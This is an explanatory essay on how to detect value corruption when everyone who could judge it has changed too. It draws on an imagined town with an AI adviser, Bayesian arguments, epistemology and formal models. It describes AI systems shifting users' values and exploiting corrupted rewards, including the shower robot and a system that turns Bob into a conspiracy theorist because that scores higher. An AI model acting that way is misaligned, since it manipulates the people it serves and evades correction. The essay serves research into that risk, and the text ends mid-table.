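# Detecting corrupted value change when everyone who could judge it has changed too

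## What the problem is and what counts as corruption

Value change is a change in what a person or a group cares about for its own sake. People's values change when they grow up, convert, emigrate or have children, and societies' values change over generations. When a change is for the worse, somebody is usually still around to object, such as an old friend, a parent or a neighbouring country. Corruption is harder to detect when the change has also reached everyone who might have objected. They approve of their new values, just as they would if their values had really improved. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have begun to ask how anyone could tell the two cases apart.

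In an imaginary town, people take their questions about money, marriage and difficult neighbours to the same AI adviser for thirty years. In a survey in the first year, they rate the importance of privacy at 80 out of 100 on average. In the thirtieth year, the average is 40. Nearly everyone approves of the change. They remember the old attitude as a kind of nervousness and are glad it's gone. Nobody, including the company that runs the adviser, intended the change.

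### What has changed in the town

Here, a value is something a person or group cares about for its own sake. Much of the fall from 80 to 40 might not be a change in values in this sense. Suppose many residents cared about privacy in the first year because they feared burglars and blackmailers, and have since come to believe that the adviser keeps both away. They still want to be safe, but they no longer think they need as much privacy for that. If their belief about the adviser is false, we could in principle test this by showing them the burglaries and seeing whether the ratings rise back towards 80. Any part of the fall that remains once residents have correct information may be value change.

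The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2022) draws the line slightly differently in *Understanding value change*. He suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that a value change is one kind of belief change, and new evidence or experience can justify it. The line then runs between beliefs about burglars and beliefs about whether privacy matters, and the town still falls on the same side of it.

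An average also hides who changed. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, cited by van de Poel, holds that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values shift mostly as one generation replaces another. Other studies van de Poel cites find that values also change later in life, after migration or a financial crisis. Suppose half the town's present residents were adults in the first year and have come down only to 60, while the other half grew up with the adviser and answer 20. The average is 40, but the younger half had no change to notice because none of them ever held the older value.

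The approval might also be insincere. Van de Poel borrows from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri the idea of pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone in a group follows a norm they privately dislike because they believe the others favour it. Her example is female genital cutting in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where surveys found that the practice was widespread but personal support for it was low. If this were happening in the town, a secret ballot would quickly reveal it, so the harder case is one in which the townspeople's approval is sincere.

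*Drift* is gradual value change that nobody chose, whether for better or worse. *Corruption* is a value change for the worse by a stated standard. A *judge* is any person, group or AI system whose verdict people use to decide whether a value change was good. *Shared corruption* is corruption that has also changed the judges, so that the judges approve of it. If the town has shared corruption, its residents are both judges and judged, and the adviser may be both as well.

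Knowing how a change in values came about is not enough to tell whether it was corruption. Van de Poel describes the introduction of the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands in the early 1960s. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same concern now favoured prescribing it. Women could also take it for medical reasons, so using it did not reveal anything about their sex lives, and by 1976 some 40 per cent of Dutch women were taking it. Private attitudes to sex had begun to loosen before the pill arrived, and the public norm followed. A reader can accept this whole account and still call the result progress, regress or neither, or be unsure. Van de Poel gives no verdict, which would require a standard for judging the change.

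### Four standards

The most obvious standard is the town's own earlier values. By this standard, the change is corruption if the people of the first year, judging by the values they held then, would have considered it a loss. Detecting corruption then means finding out what those people cared about and what they would have thought of life in the thirtieth year. Both are hard to establish, but they are questions about the past, and evidence about the past can survive unaffected by later changes in values.

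By this standard, improvements count as corruptions too. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and thought slavery justified because it allowed some people to live well. By Aristotle's values, abolition was a loss. A defender of the standard can soften this objection a little by pointing out that people also have wishes about their own wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette and want not to want it, and the townspeople of the first year may have hoped to become less anxious about privacy. So besides a record of the 80, one would need to know which departures from 80 they would have welcomed.

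Another standard is where the town would have ended up if its people had reflected well, with more time and better information, and without flattery or fear. This standard rests on *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some idealizing procedure. Someone who believes in moral facts could also expect well-informed people to value the right things, but for the idealizing subjectivist, there is no fact about what is valuable for a person apart from the result of that procedure. By this standard, the fall is corruption if ideal reflection would have left privacy somewhere near 80, so detecting corruption means detecting the distance between the real town and the hypothetical one.

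Nobody can measure that distance before deciding which reflection is the ideal one. There is no independent right answer to check a reflection procedure against, because the procedure's output is supposed to define the right answer. The designer also can't simply require the procedure to improve people's knowledge and leave their values alone, because people have no finished list of ultimate values to hold fixed. They have a tangle of habits, wishes and half-held principles, which the procedure is meant to put in order. Some procedures, such as hypnosis or a blow to the head, are plainly bad, but the designer still needs grounds for excluding them.

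Requiring full information may not be neutral, because each thing a person learns changes how they respond to the next. Two people who eventually read the same library in different orders may therefore end up with different values. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, asks what the order should be, such as world history before Western philosophy, or Eastern philosophy before either. Full information also doesn't determine how to settle a conflict between two things a person already wants.

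Letting people choose the procedure themselves may not help, because by the thirtieth year the townspeople would quite likely say that the best way to think something over is to talk to the adviser. Asking which procedure they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. People's endorsement of a procedure afterwards is weak evidence for it, because successful brainwashing also produces endorsement. Van de Poel says in a footnote that deciding which conditions are ideal already takes a value judgment, one that does not reduce to anybody's desires. An admirer of the adviser can therefore maintain that thirty years with a patient, well-informed counsellor was the ideal reflection, while a critic who agrees about everything that happened in the town can still reply that reflection with a single counsellor is never ideal.

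The standard is still somewhat useful. If nearly every procedure that anyone finds plausible leads people to reject the change, it matters less which procedure is best. No one knows how often that would happen.

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks, so their standard doesn't change when people's values do. On their view, the town's values have been corrupted if privacy really matters about as much as people used to think. Detecting the corruption then requires knowing the moral truth, and van de Poel notes that realists have difficulty explaining how people get access to it. If people get that access through moral feeling and moral argument, they are relying on faculties that thirty years with the adviser may have distorted.

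Another exchange under *The Long (Self-)Correction* shows how much depends on that access. A commenter imagines someone trying to factor an enormous number who finds the factors 2 and 7, then searches for another hundred years and finds nothing more. A stranger supplies a further factor, which division confirms. The stranger then hypnotizes the person, who wakes up convinced that the complete factorization is 2 × 2. The commenter wanted to show that a careful process can miss crucial information and fail to tell help from harm. A second commenter objected that factoring has a right answer whatever method one uses, whereas for a subjectivist the procedure serves no further goal. The objection seems correct, but the story is still useful because any bystander can multiply 2 by 2 and see that the person has been misled. Nobody has a comparable way to check a view about privacy, even if there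 is a truth about it.

The remaining standard judges a value change by how it came about, whatever the new values are. A *legitimate value change* is one that came about in an acceptable way, and a corrupted one came about in some other way, for instance because the adviser flattered people into it. Detecting corruption therefore means finding out what caused the change. This is in tension with van de Poel's view that explaining a value change and evaluating it are largely separate tasks. He allows people's actual reasons to inform the evaluation but not to decide it, whereas the process standard implies that some explanations do decide it.

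The four standards can disagree about the same town. If an adviser argued honestly and well, the town might end up corrupt by its earlier values but not by the standard of process. A manipulative adviser might, by luck, push people towards the moral truth. Someone who says the town has "gone wrong" therefore has to name a standard before evidence can bear on the claim.

### Where the question arose

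The worry that helpful machines might corrupt people's values is fairly recent. Dai set it out around 2018, in one of several of his posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. Much AI alignment research aims at systems that do what their users want, and Dai asked what happens if those wants are themselves fragile. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. They can also err badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary but that an attacker has crafted to cause errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to hold up better in either case.

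On this argument, an AI system could do harm without bad intentions. It could give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development cannot keep up and their values give more or less random answers. It could offer pleasures that are irresistible to one part of a person's motivation. It could also do damage by trying to find out what people like. An adviser that tries many things and keeps whatever gets the strongest response is in effect searching for adversarial examples, since some of the strongest responses will be malfunctions. And if users ask for moral arguments, it may supply some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The town's adviser could have done any of this while sincerely trying to help.

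Other people's AI systems might corrupt a person's values on purpose, and Dai thought the attacker had the advantage in such cases. A manipulator can easily test for success by checking whether the target now holds the desired view. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to write down a test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators away but also stop the person's moral growth.

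One early objection was that a person's values are the measure of what is good for that person, so those values cannot be mistaken. Dai replied that people's values probably make sense only within a small range of situations, and that it seems wrong to treat the noise outside that range as what someone really wants. The reply is attractive, but it relies on a standard other than present approval. The other early objection was that humans, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when their gut reactions have stopped making sense. They sometimes can, but reasoning and gut reaction can err in the same direction, as when someone argues their way to a conclusion they already wanted.

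A second line of thought, about how humanity should decide how to use its future, had meanwhile led to a proposal that depends on trustworthy judges. In interviews from 2018 that MichaelA collects, MacAskill described a *long reflection*, in which humanity first brings the risk of its own extinction close to zero and then spends perhaps ten thousand years, with ten billion people taking part, working out what is of value before it does anything irreversible. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it, and preferred to have such systems offer arguments and let people decide.

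In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase plan. According to *What is existential security*, humanity would first reach a state in which the danger of catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, then act on its conclusions. The book, as quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), describes the aim as a final answer about the best kind of future. That might be "the true answer (if truth is applicable to moral questions)" or, failing that, whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord therefore starts with the realist's standard and falls back on the idealizer's. If people never converge, he would look for the best conciliation between the remaining views. He guessed that the reflection would be worth spending centuries or more on. In a 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's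 *The Precipice* episode, he added that nobody needs to settle the nature of goodness now, so long as humanity avoids the futures clearly among the worst.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, objects that this makes the problem sound like a shortage of time. Dai thinks people are too flawed to build very powerful technology safely, and that more thinking by flawed thinkers may not help. Of the eight flaws Dai lists, several bear directly on whether people could judge their own change: they are bad at philosophy and do not realise it, they are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments, and they do not understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to fix these flaws. Dai is modestly hopeful because humans have, "seemingly, mysteriously", made progress on such matters over a very long period. Perhaps they can continue if they preserve the conditions for it and give nobody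 the power to derail it permanently.

One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* attributed the apparent moral progress to technology, which has made decent behaviour easier (the rich no longer need slaves) and strengthened the incentives against public cruelty. If so, the progress could stop or reverse if the incentives disappear or reverse. Another commenter proposed holding later generations to the values of 2026, but conceded that if past civilisations had done the same with their own values, they would have locked in the obedience of wives.

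Ord replied in the same discussion and mostly agreed. He sees the self-correction as part of the long reflection, describing how people would have to change during it. He would also leave the process as informal as it has always been, since a formal structure might make it easier to get stuck.

Dai and Ord still disagree about the order of events. Dai thinks humanity cannot count itself secure until the self-correction is largely complete, because in the early stages the process could settle into a wrong answer, or people could end it too soon out of shared overconfidence. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry records a similar doubt about treating security and reflection as separate stages, because reducing risk and keeping moral options open interfere with each other. Ord would still deal with the urgent dangers first. He grants that there may be traps along the way, and that it is a simplification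 to suppose they can all be removed beforehand. But three thousand years of progress in poor conditions make him optimistic, and he expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. But the town's rating for privacy also fell slowly, by an average of one and a third points a year, and the people who might have noticed were changing with it.

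## Why the approval of changed judges is weak evidence

Suppose a visitor in the thirtieth year asks the town's residents whether it is good that they care less about privacy, and nearly all of them say yes. The residents know their own lives better than the visitor does, but they judge the change by the values they hold when asked, and the change has altered those values. They would approve whether their values had improved or the adviser had corrupted them, so the visitor can't tell from their approval which of the two happened.

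The argument has limits. People judge by facts as well as values, so a resident who learned that the adviser had been selling her secrets might change her mind. The change may also have left some values intact, so someone who has stopped caring about privacy may care as much as ever about honesty and can still ask whether the adviser was honest. And the argument doesn't suggest that the change was bad, only that approval is a poor way to find out.

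People often rely on approval of this kind when they choose something because they expect to be glad of it later. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines this habit. It works well for deciding to finish a paper instead of going to a film, but it fails for deciding to take a drug that would make a person choose terribly and feel delighted with the choices. Harman is more interested in cases where the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who has a child now will love that child and be glad she had it, but if she waits, she will be glad of that too, so she can't use her future gladness to decide. Someone who joins the army reserves may come to prize toughness and respect for authority, and will then approve of having joined on the basis of values he acquired there.

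Harman considers a principle that might justify such reasoning. Under this principle, a person should adopt a preference she expects to hold later, provided that it will be reasonable and that she won't then be "in a worse epistemic or evaluative position". The visitor is trying to find out whether people in the town are now in a worse position to evaluate privacy, and so can't assume that the second condition is met.

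### The town in numbers

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, makes the argument more precise. To keep things simple, suppose that every value change is either a corruption or an improvement, and let the standard be where good reflection would have left the town. Before asking anyone, the visitor puts the probability of corruption at 0.2. She also thinks the residents are 95 per cent likely to approve, whichever it was. After hearing them approve, her probability should be

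(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.2.

Among 1,000 such towns, 200 are corrupt and 190 of those approve, while 800 have improved and 760 of those approve. Of the 950 approving towns, 190 are corrupt, which is one in five, the same share as among all 1,000. The result would be the same if approval were 60 per cent likely in both cases, because only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters. Asking ten thousand residents doesn't help if the ratio is one for each of them.

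Now let the visitor give her own verdict. She has never used the adviser, and she disapproves of 70 per cent of corruptions and 10 per cent of improvements. If she disapproves of this change, the probability of corruption rises to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64.

If the visitor approves, the estimated probability of corruption falls to about 0.08. She misses three corruptions in ten, and more than a third of the changes she objects to are improvements. Her verdict still moves the estimate more than the whole town's does, because hers depends on whether the change was a corruption or an improvement. A second visitor would add as much evidence only if her mistakes were independent of the first visitor's.

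In practice, the hard part would be finding out that the visitor's rates are 70 and 10. Someone would have to compare her past verdicts with the truth about past changes. If the residents did this using their present values, they would mark her wrong whenever she disliked something they had come to like.

AI developers face a similar problem when they ask a model about the values they trained into it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic trains the models on documents like it. The company hopes Claude will endorse these values after careful reflection. A model might well endorse whatever values its training had given it, so its agreement would be weak evidence that they are the right ones. Anthropic doesn't present Claude's endorsement as proof. Its stated reasons for seeking endorsement are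 that it is good for Claude and that merely imposed values tend to be brittle. Anthropic also wants to hear if Claude disagrees, and disagreement would probably be more informative, since the training pushes toward agreement.

### The pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers study a similar problem under the name *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well a person is thinking rather than about the subject of her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. Aisha is flying an unpressurized plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. Aisha feels clear-headed, but she would feel that way even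 if she were hypoxic. Many philosophers conclude that she should become much less confident about the fuel, even if her calculation is correct.

A judge who may have been changed can't simply check her reasoning again, for a reason David Christensen gives in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). He imagines solving an easy logic puzzle and then learning that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles almost invariably wrong without noticing anything amiss. It would be absurd for him to argue that his answer is plainly right and that he must therefore be one of the immune 20 per cent, because affected people would say the same. So he has to set his reasoning aside, at least partly, even if it was flawless. A friend who didn't drink the coffee can go on trusting the same reasoning. If the question were how much medicine to give a critically ill patient, Christensen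 thinks he would be obliged to have someone else confirm the answer.

A resident who says "I've thought about privacy carefully, so the adviser can't have distorted my view" is making the drugged man's argument. The pilot is better off than the resident. She has an altimeter, and she knows what thin air does because people with enough oxygen have studied people without it. No one has studied the effects of thirty years with an adviser in this way. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) also assumes, for simplicity, that hypoxia doesn't impair the pilot's ability to work out how to respond to the news that she may be hypoxic. That assumption is harder to make about the residents, who might well ask the adviser how to respond to a warning about it.

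Elga's own argument points to a deeper difference, between misapplying your standards of reasoning and having the wrong standards. He imagines a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard and came away with Oxford's view of a philosophical dispute. If both universities teach the same standards but their students are too easily impressed by the local experts, the scholar has probably broken his own standards, like the pilot, and should be less confident. If the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the scholar has no special reason for doubt and may reasonably consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. He may still have learned the wrong standards, but Elga thinks this worry is no worse than the general sceptical worry that any consistent set of beliefs might be unjustified.

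If the adviser changed what the residents care about, and they apply their new values consistently, they look more like the second scholar than like the pilot. By Elga's reasoning, they may keep their view of privacy and call themselves lucky. *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Joshua Schechter's reply to Elga, opens with the natural contrary thought that a belief caused by an irrelevant factor doesn't solely reflect the evidence. But even if Elga is right that the residents may keep their belief, he hasn't given the visitor a reason to treat it as evidence, since the residents of a corrupt town would call themselves lucky too. In a real town the two kinds of influence would probably be mixed. The adviser might have changed some values and also made people careless about applying the ones they kept, and the pilot's caution applies to that carelessness.

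### A civilization with one shared flaw

Shared error can also mislead people whose official values haven't changed. A civilization might decide permanently to produce as much pleasure as it can. Its AI systems design the physical arrangements that produce the pleasure, and one of them finds a convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much from the same resources. The argument is convincing only because of a flaw in the system's reasoning, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Every AI system in the civilization has the same flaw, so they all approve the argument when they review it.

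This is a disaster by the civilization's own standard, so it resembles the pilot's error more than the second scholar's good fortune. Unlike in the pilot's case, everyone in this civilization has the same impairment. If that impairment produces all of their approving reviews, a thousand reviews are no stronger evidence than one.

The civilization could try to protect itself by locking in the design as well as the goal, but if the original design was poor, it would be stuck with it. It could try to block arguments that exploit flaws in reasoning, but its systems would have to use the same flawed reasoning to recognise those arguments. It could forbid its systems to do any philosophy, but then it could never correct an earlier mistake. A more promising plan is to repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many kinds of people and machines check it. That could work well if at least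 some of the checkers lack the flaw and the others take notice when they object.

### Checking a source against itself

If the residents tested the adviser by its results, they would judge those results by values that the adviser helped to form. They might review 1,000 pieces of advice from the past thirty years and find that 970 turned out well, but that count would depend on what those values led them to see as a good outcome.

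This is an example of *epistemic circularity*, in which someone argues that a source of belief is reliable using premises that depend on that same source. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) illustrates it with the senses. To check whether someone really saw a goldfinch outside the window, another person can look for herself or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. Even if 97 per cent of the beliefs checked in this way turned out to be true, the argument for trusting the senses would still depend on the senses.

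Alston concludes that if people can be justified in trusting what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, the circular argument can give them a justified belief that their eyes are reliable. But it can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts that their eyes are reliable, because that person will doubt the premises too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later remark by Alston that a believer in crystal balls could likewise say that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its record will show that it is. Similarly, the residents' list may give them good reason to trust the adviser if it is sound, but they will have the same list, with the same 970 successes, if it isn't.

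The pilot, Aisha, could produce an equally worthless record. Some philosophers think she may keep believing she has enough fuel while also believing she has probably reasoned badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could then do a series of such calculations, mark each answer correct because she believes it, and conclude from her perfect score that she was never impaired.

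In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, David James Barnett (2013) defends a qualified version of the view that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a questionable source about its own reliability. The problem may simply be trusting a questionable source on any subject. If so, the residents gain nothing by asking "Does privacy matter?" instead of "Have we been corrupted?", because both answers are open to the same doubt.

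Adding a second judge may not help, because two judges can drift together. Companies that build AI products often have both people and an AI judge score the products' answers. *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors*, a blog post for engineers, warns that both change over time. People tire or leave, and a new version of the judging model can shift the average score on the same answers by three to eight points. Suppose the people and the AI judge both give a batch of answers 70 out of 100 in January. By June the people have become more lenient and give the same batch 76, while the AI judge still gives it 70. The six-point gap is a sign that at least one judge has changed. If the company then adjusts the AI judge until it also gives 76, the gap disappears, although the people are still more lenient than they were in January. To detect the drift, the company has to hold one judge fixed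 while the other changes.

Something similar could happen in the town. Each year the company that runs the adviser surveys the residents and adjusts the adviser to match their values, while the residents keep asking it questions. The adviser and the residents could agree almost perfectly in all thirty years while the rating for privacy falls from 80 to 40.

### Moral learning

Discounting the approval of people whose values have changed does not discredit moral progress, because there can be other good reasons to call a change an improvement. People who came to see slavery as wrong approved of the change in themselves, and their approval was no better as evidence than the town's, but the case for abolition never depended on it. Enslaved people had condemned slavery all along, and their verdict did not depend on a change in the slaveholders' values. Some arguments also persuaded people who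 still held the older values and were therefore judging by the old standard.

Miriam Schoenfield (2022) raises a harder problem. When people notice a reason to doubt their own judgment, they sometimes give up the belief in question and sometimes keep it. Schoenfield argues that no reasoning aimed purely at truth can settle which to do. If she is right, any truth-based reason for the pilot to drop her belief about the fuel would also lead her to doubt everything else. Likewise, any such reason for the residents to doubt their view of privacy would also lead them to doubt the rest of their values.

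A resident can go on thinking that privacy matters little and still have a practical reason to vote to invite the visitor. The visit is a small burden if the change was good and could be very valuable if it wasn't. Because this reason is practical, it is compatible with Schoenfield's argument. It weakens as the precautions become more burdensome, and it would hardly justify undoing thirty years of change.

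Ignoring changed judges altogether would also be a mistake, because they may know things nobody else knows. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on parents' testimony about the value of having children, even if nobody can imagine parenthood beforehand. She discusses the objection that such testimony is unreliable because parents are glad their own children exist. A visitor to the town could allow for a similar bias by asking residents what they do differently now, what they have gained and what they miss. Their answers could depend on what actually happened to them, even if their overall verdict would be the same whatever had happened.

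### Dissent, inconsistency and regret

The example with approval at 95 per cent either way assumes that corruption leaves no more dissent than improvement does, which may rarely be true. Suppose a resident picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of disapproving if the town is corrupt, but only a 5 per cent chance if it has improved. One approving resident then lowers the probability of corruption from 0.2 to about 0.17, while one disapproving resident raises it to 0.5. Dissent is much stronger evidence than approval here, provided the visitor picks at random. If she keeps asking until she finds a dissenter, she learns almost nothing from finding one, because even a town that has improved will have some.

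Inconsistency can also be a clue. Residents might tell the survey that privacy matters little and still lower their voices when the adviser is on. Even on Elga's view, signs that people are breaking their own standards are a reason for caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if people's eyesight failed at random, they would end up with many contradictory beliefs and would notice, whereas if it failed systematically, their beliefs could fit together and they might not notice. Similarly, an adviser that distorted different people's values in different ways would be easier to catch than one that moved everyone's values smoothly in the same direction.

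Neither inconsistency nor regret shows whether a change is for the better. Slaveholders who had begun to believe in human equality were inconsistent too, and when nearly any old custom ends, even a bad one, some people regret it. To use these clues properly, the visitor would need to know how much dissent, inconsistency and regret good changes usually produce, but nobody has measured that for whole societies.

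The clues may also disappear. Residents who notice a contradiction in their values may ask the adviser to help them resolve it, and the adviser may favour the newer value. If the older residents came down only to 60 while the younger ones answer 20, most of the regret is probably among the old. Most of them will have died by the sixtieth year. If later generations answer as the young do now, the average will then be close to 20, and hardly anyone alive will think that is low.

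## Formal models of corrupted and changing evaluators

The visitor's verdict was useful because the adviser had never influenced her. A group that doesn't know which of its members have changed has to work out how many people like her it needs and how to recognise them. Engineers and computer scientists have answered these questions for simplified cases, starting with computers that have to find their own faulty parts.

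### Units that test one another

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a machine whose units test one another, each test ending in a pass or a fail. A sound unit's tests are always correct, but a faulty unit may pass another faulty unit or fail a sound one. The problem is to identify the faulty units from the test results alone.

Suppose there are five units, A to E, and each tests the other four. A, B and C pass one another and fail D and E, while D and E pass each other and fail A, B and C. Units that all pass one another are either all sound or all faulty, because a sound unit would have failed a faulty one. If at most two units are faulty, A, B and C must be sound, so D and E are faulty, as their tests showed.

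If three units could be faulty, the same results could also mean that D and E are sound and that A, B and C are faulty but happen to pass one another. The twenty results fit both explanations equally well. Preparata and colleagues proved that a machine needs at least 2t + 1 units to locate up to t faulty ones from one round of tests, so the sound units must be a majority. That number is enough if every unit tests every other.

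With fewer tests, a working majority may not be enough to identify every faulty unit. Suppose at most two of the five units are faulty, and they are arranged in a ring where each tests only the next. If A fails E's test and the other units pass, then either A alone is faulty or A and B both are. An engineer can still make progress by replacing A, which is faulty in either case, and testing again.

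Opinions in the town could form the same pattern as the twenty results. Suppose residents A, B and C grew up with the adviser, while D and E are older and remember life before it. The younger three think the older two are anxious, and the older two think the younger three are careless. These opinions don't show whether the young or the old have gone wrong. A majority vote would favour the young, by a growing margin as the old die.

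Eventually, all the evaluators approve of one another. Preparata and colleagues note that when units test each other in a ring and every test passes, either no unit is faulty or all of them are. They could rule out total failure by assuming a limit on the number of faults, which is reasonable for parts that wear out separately. That assumption is much less reasonable for people who have all used the same adviser for thirty years, because the adviser may have changed them all in the same way.

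*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) applies the model to institutions that audit one another, such as government agencies, banks or hospitals. Corrupt members can coordinate, and can tell the truth when it suits them. Unless the honest members outnumber the corrupt ones, nobody can be certain of identifying even one honest member. In a well-connected network, a majority of one is enough to classify almost everybody, even if each member audits only a limited number of others. But if a network breaks into small pieces when it loses a few members, even 99 per cent honesty may not be enough, because corrupt members at the junctions can cut the honest ones off from one another.

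*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2018) sets the easier goal of finding a single honest member, who could then vouch for others. Every network has a minimum number of corrupt members needed to make this impossible. If at most half that many are corrupt, a fast procedure finds an honest member. But a plotter would have trouble computing whom to corrupt, if a standard conjecture about computationally hard problems is true.

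This is good news for a country whose enemies can corrupt only a few officials, but no one has to choose targets when an influence reaches everyone. Jin and colleagues also explain that real corruption is harder to catch than their model suggests, because honest auditors make mistakes, the agency that collects the reports may itself be corrupt, and the corrupt members may be a majority. All three could be true of the town.

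### A learner with a corrupted reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what such a learner can do if the rewards it observes may be wrong. In the paper's model, the learner moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns the true reward into the one the learner observes. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward, regardless of the true one.

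"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by *regret*, the amount of true reward a learner misses compared with one that knew from the start which world it was in. Its "no free lunch" theorem shows that when any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. Both readings may be correct, but in the mirror world the true rewards are 0 and 0.4, and corruption makes them appear as 1 and 0.6. Ten turns in the shower earn a true reward of 10 if the readings are correct and 0 in the mirror world, while ten turns in the kitchen earn 6 and 4. Either choice earns a total of 10 across the two worlds, so switching rooms gains the robot as much in one world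 as it loses in the other.

The same problem arises in the town, where residents would approve of their present life whether or not their values had been corrupted. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without first ruling out some kinds of corruption.

Everitt and colleagues say the problem is hard partly because an ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot reads the shower's reward only in the shower, where the sensor is broken. If it could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth, it would have a second estimate of that reward.

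They prove that a learner can recover the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state it knows to be safe, which may be the state itself, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote works because at most q of the observations are wrong and all the correct ones agree. If one state may be corrupt, three observations are enough. The proof also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other.

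In the town, each of the 30 years can be treated as a state from which people might judge life in year 30. If the adviser has distorted people's judgment in every year from year 11 on, then q is 20, and a majority vote is guaranteed to be correct only if it includes verdicts from more than 40 years. There are only 30, and the 20 distorted ones may agree on the wrong answer.

One verdict on life in the thirtieth year from people in a year known to be safe would be enough. People in the first year can't give it because they never saw the thirtieth, and nobody can go back to show it to them. A preserved mind from the first year, or people the adviser never reached, might be able to give it if there were independent grounds for trusting them.

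Everitt and colleagues point out that without some limit on corruption, observing one state's reward from another state doesn't help, because the learner can't tell a world where no state is corrupt from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. The same difficulty arises in the ring where every test is a pass.

Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about learners that draw on several kinds of evidence. For example, people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgments. In the town, though, the parents and storytellers have been using the adviser too. Everitt and colleagues also designed the theorem for faulty sensors, and they think irrational or mistaken evaluators probably call for different assumptions.

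A learner that has no second view of any state can still protect itself a little by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards, instead of always taking the highest. In a simple setting with plenty of good states, this keeps the average regret per step to at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

where n is the number of states. If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. If a quarter are corrupt, it is 0.75, and if all of them are, it is 1, which is no protection at all.

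### When values depend on what the AI does

The robot at least has a true reward to look for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, leave that out and give a person several reward functions, with no assumption about which is correct. They call their model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
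- a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person can be in;
- a set A of actions the AI system can take;
- a rule T that gives the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action;
- for each cognitive state θ, a reward function R_θ, which scores events as the person would score them in that state.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so if residents merely stop fearing burglars, the model may count that as a change of reward function.

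A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and scores being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them. For simplicity, doing nothing scores 0.

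If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over ten steps it reaches −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The same ten steps are worth −1,000 by his original values and +1,000 by his final values. The case is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, while the later Bob wants it always to.

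### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give the system. The table shows what the system would recommend for Bob over ten steps under each objective if he starts as his old self.

| Objective | Values used for scoring | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Influence him | Can favour making people easier to please |
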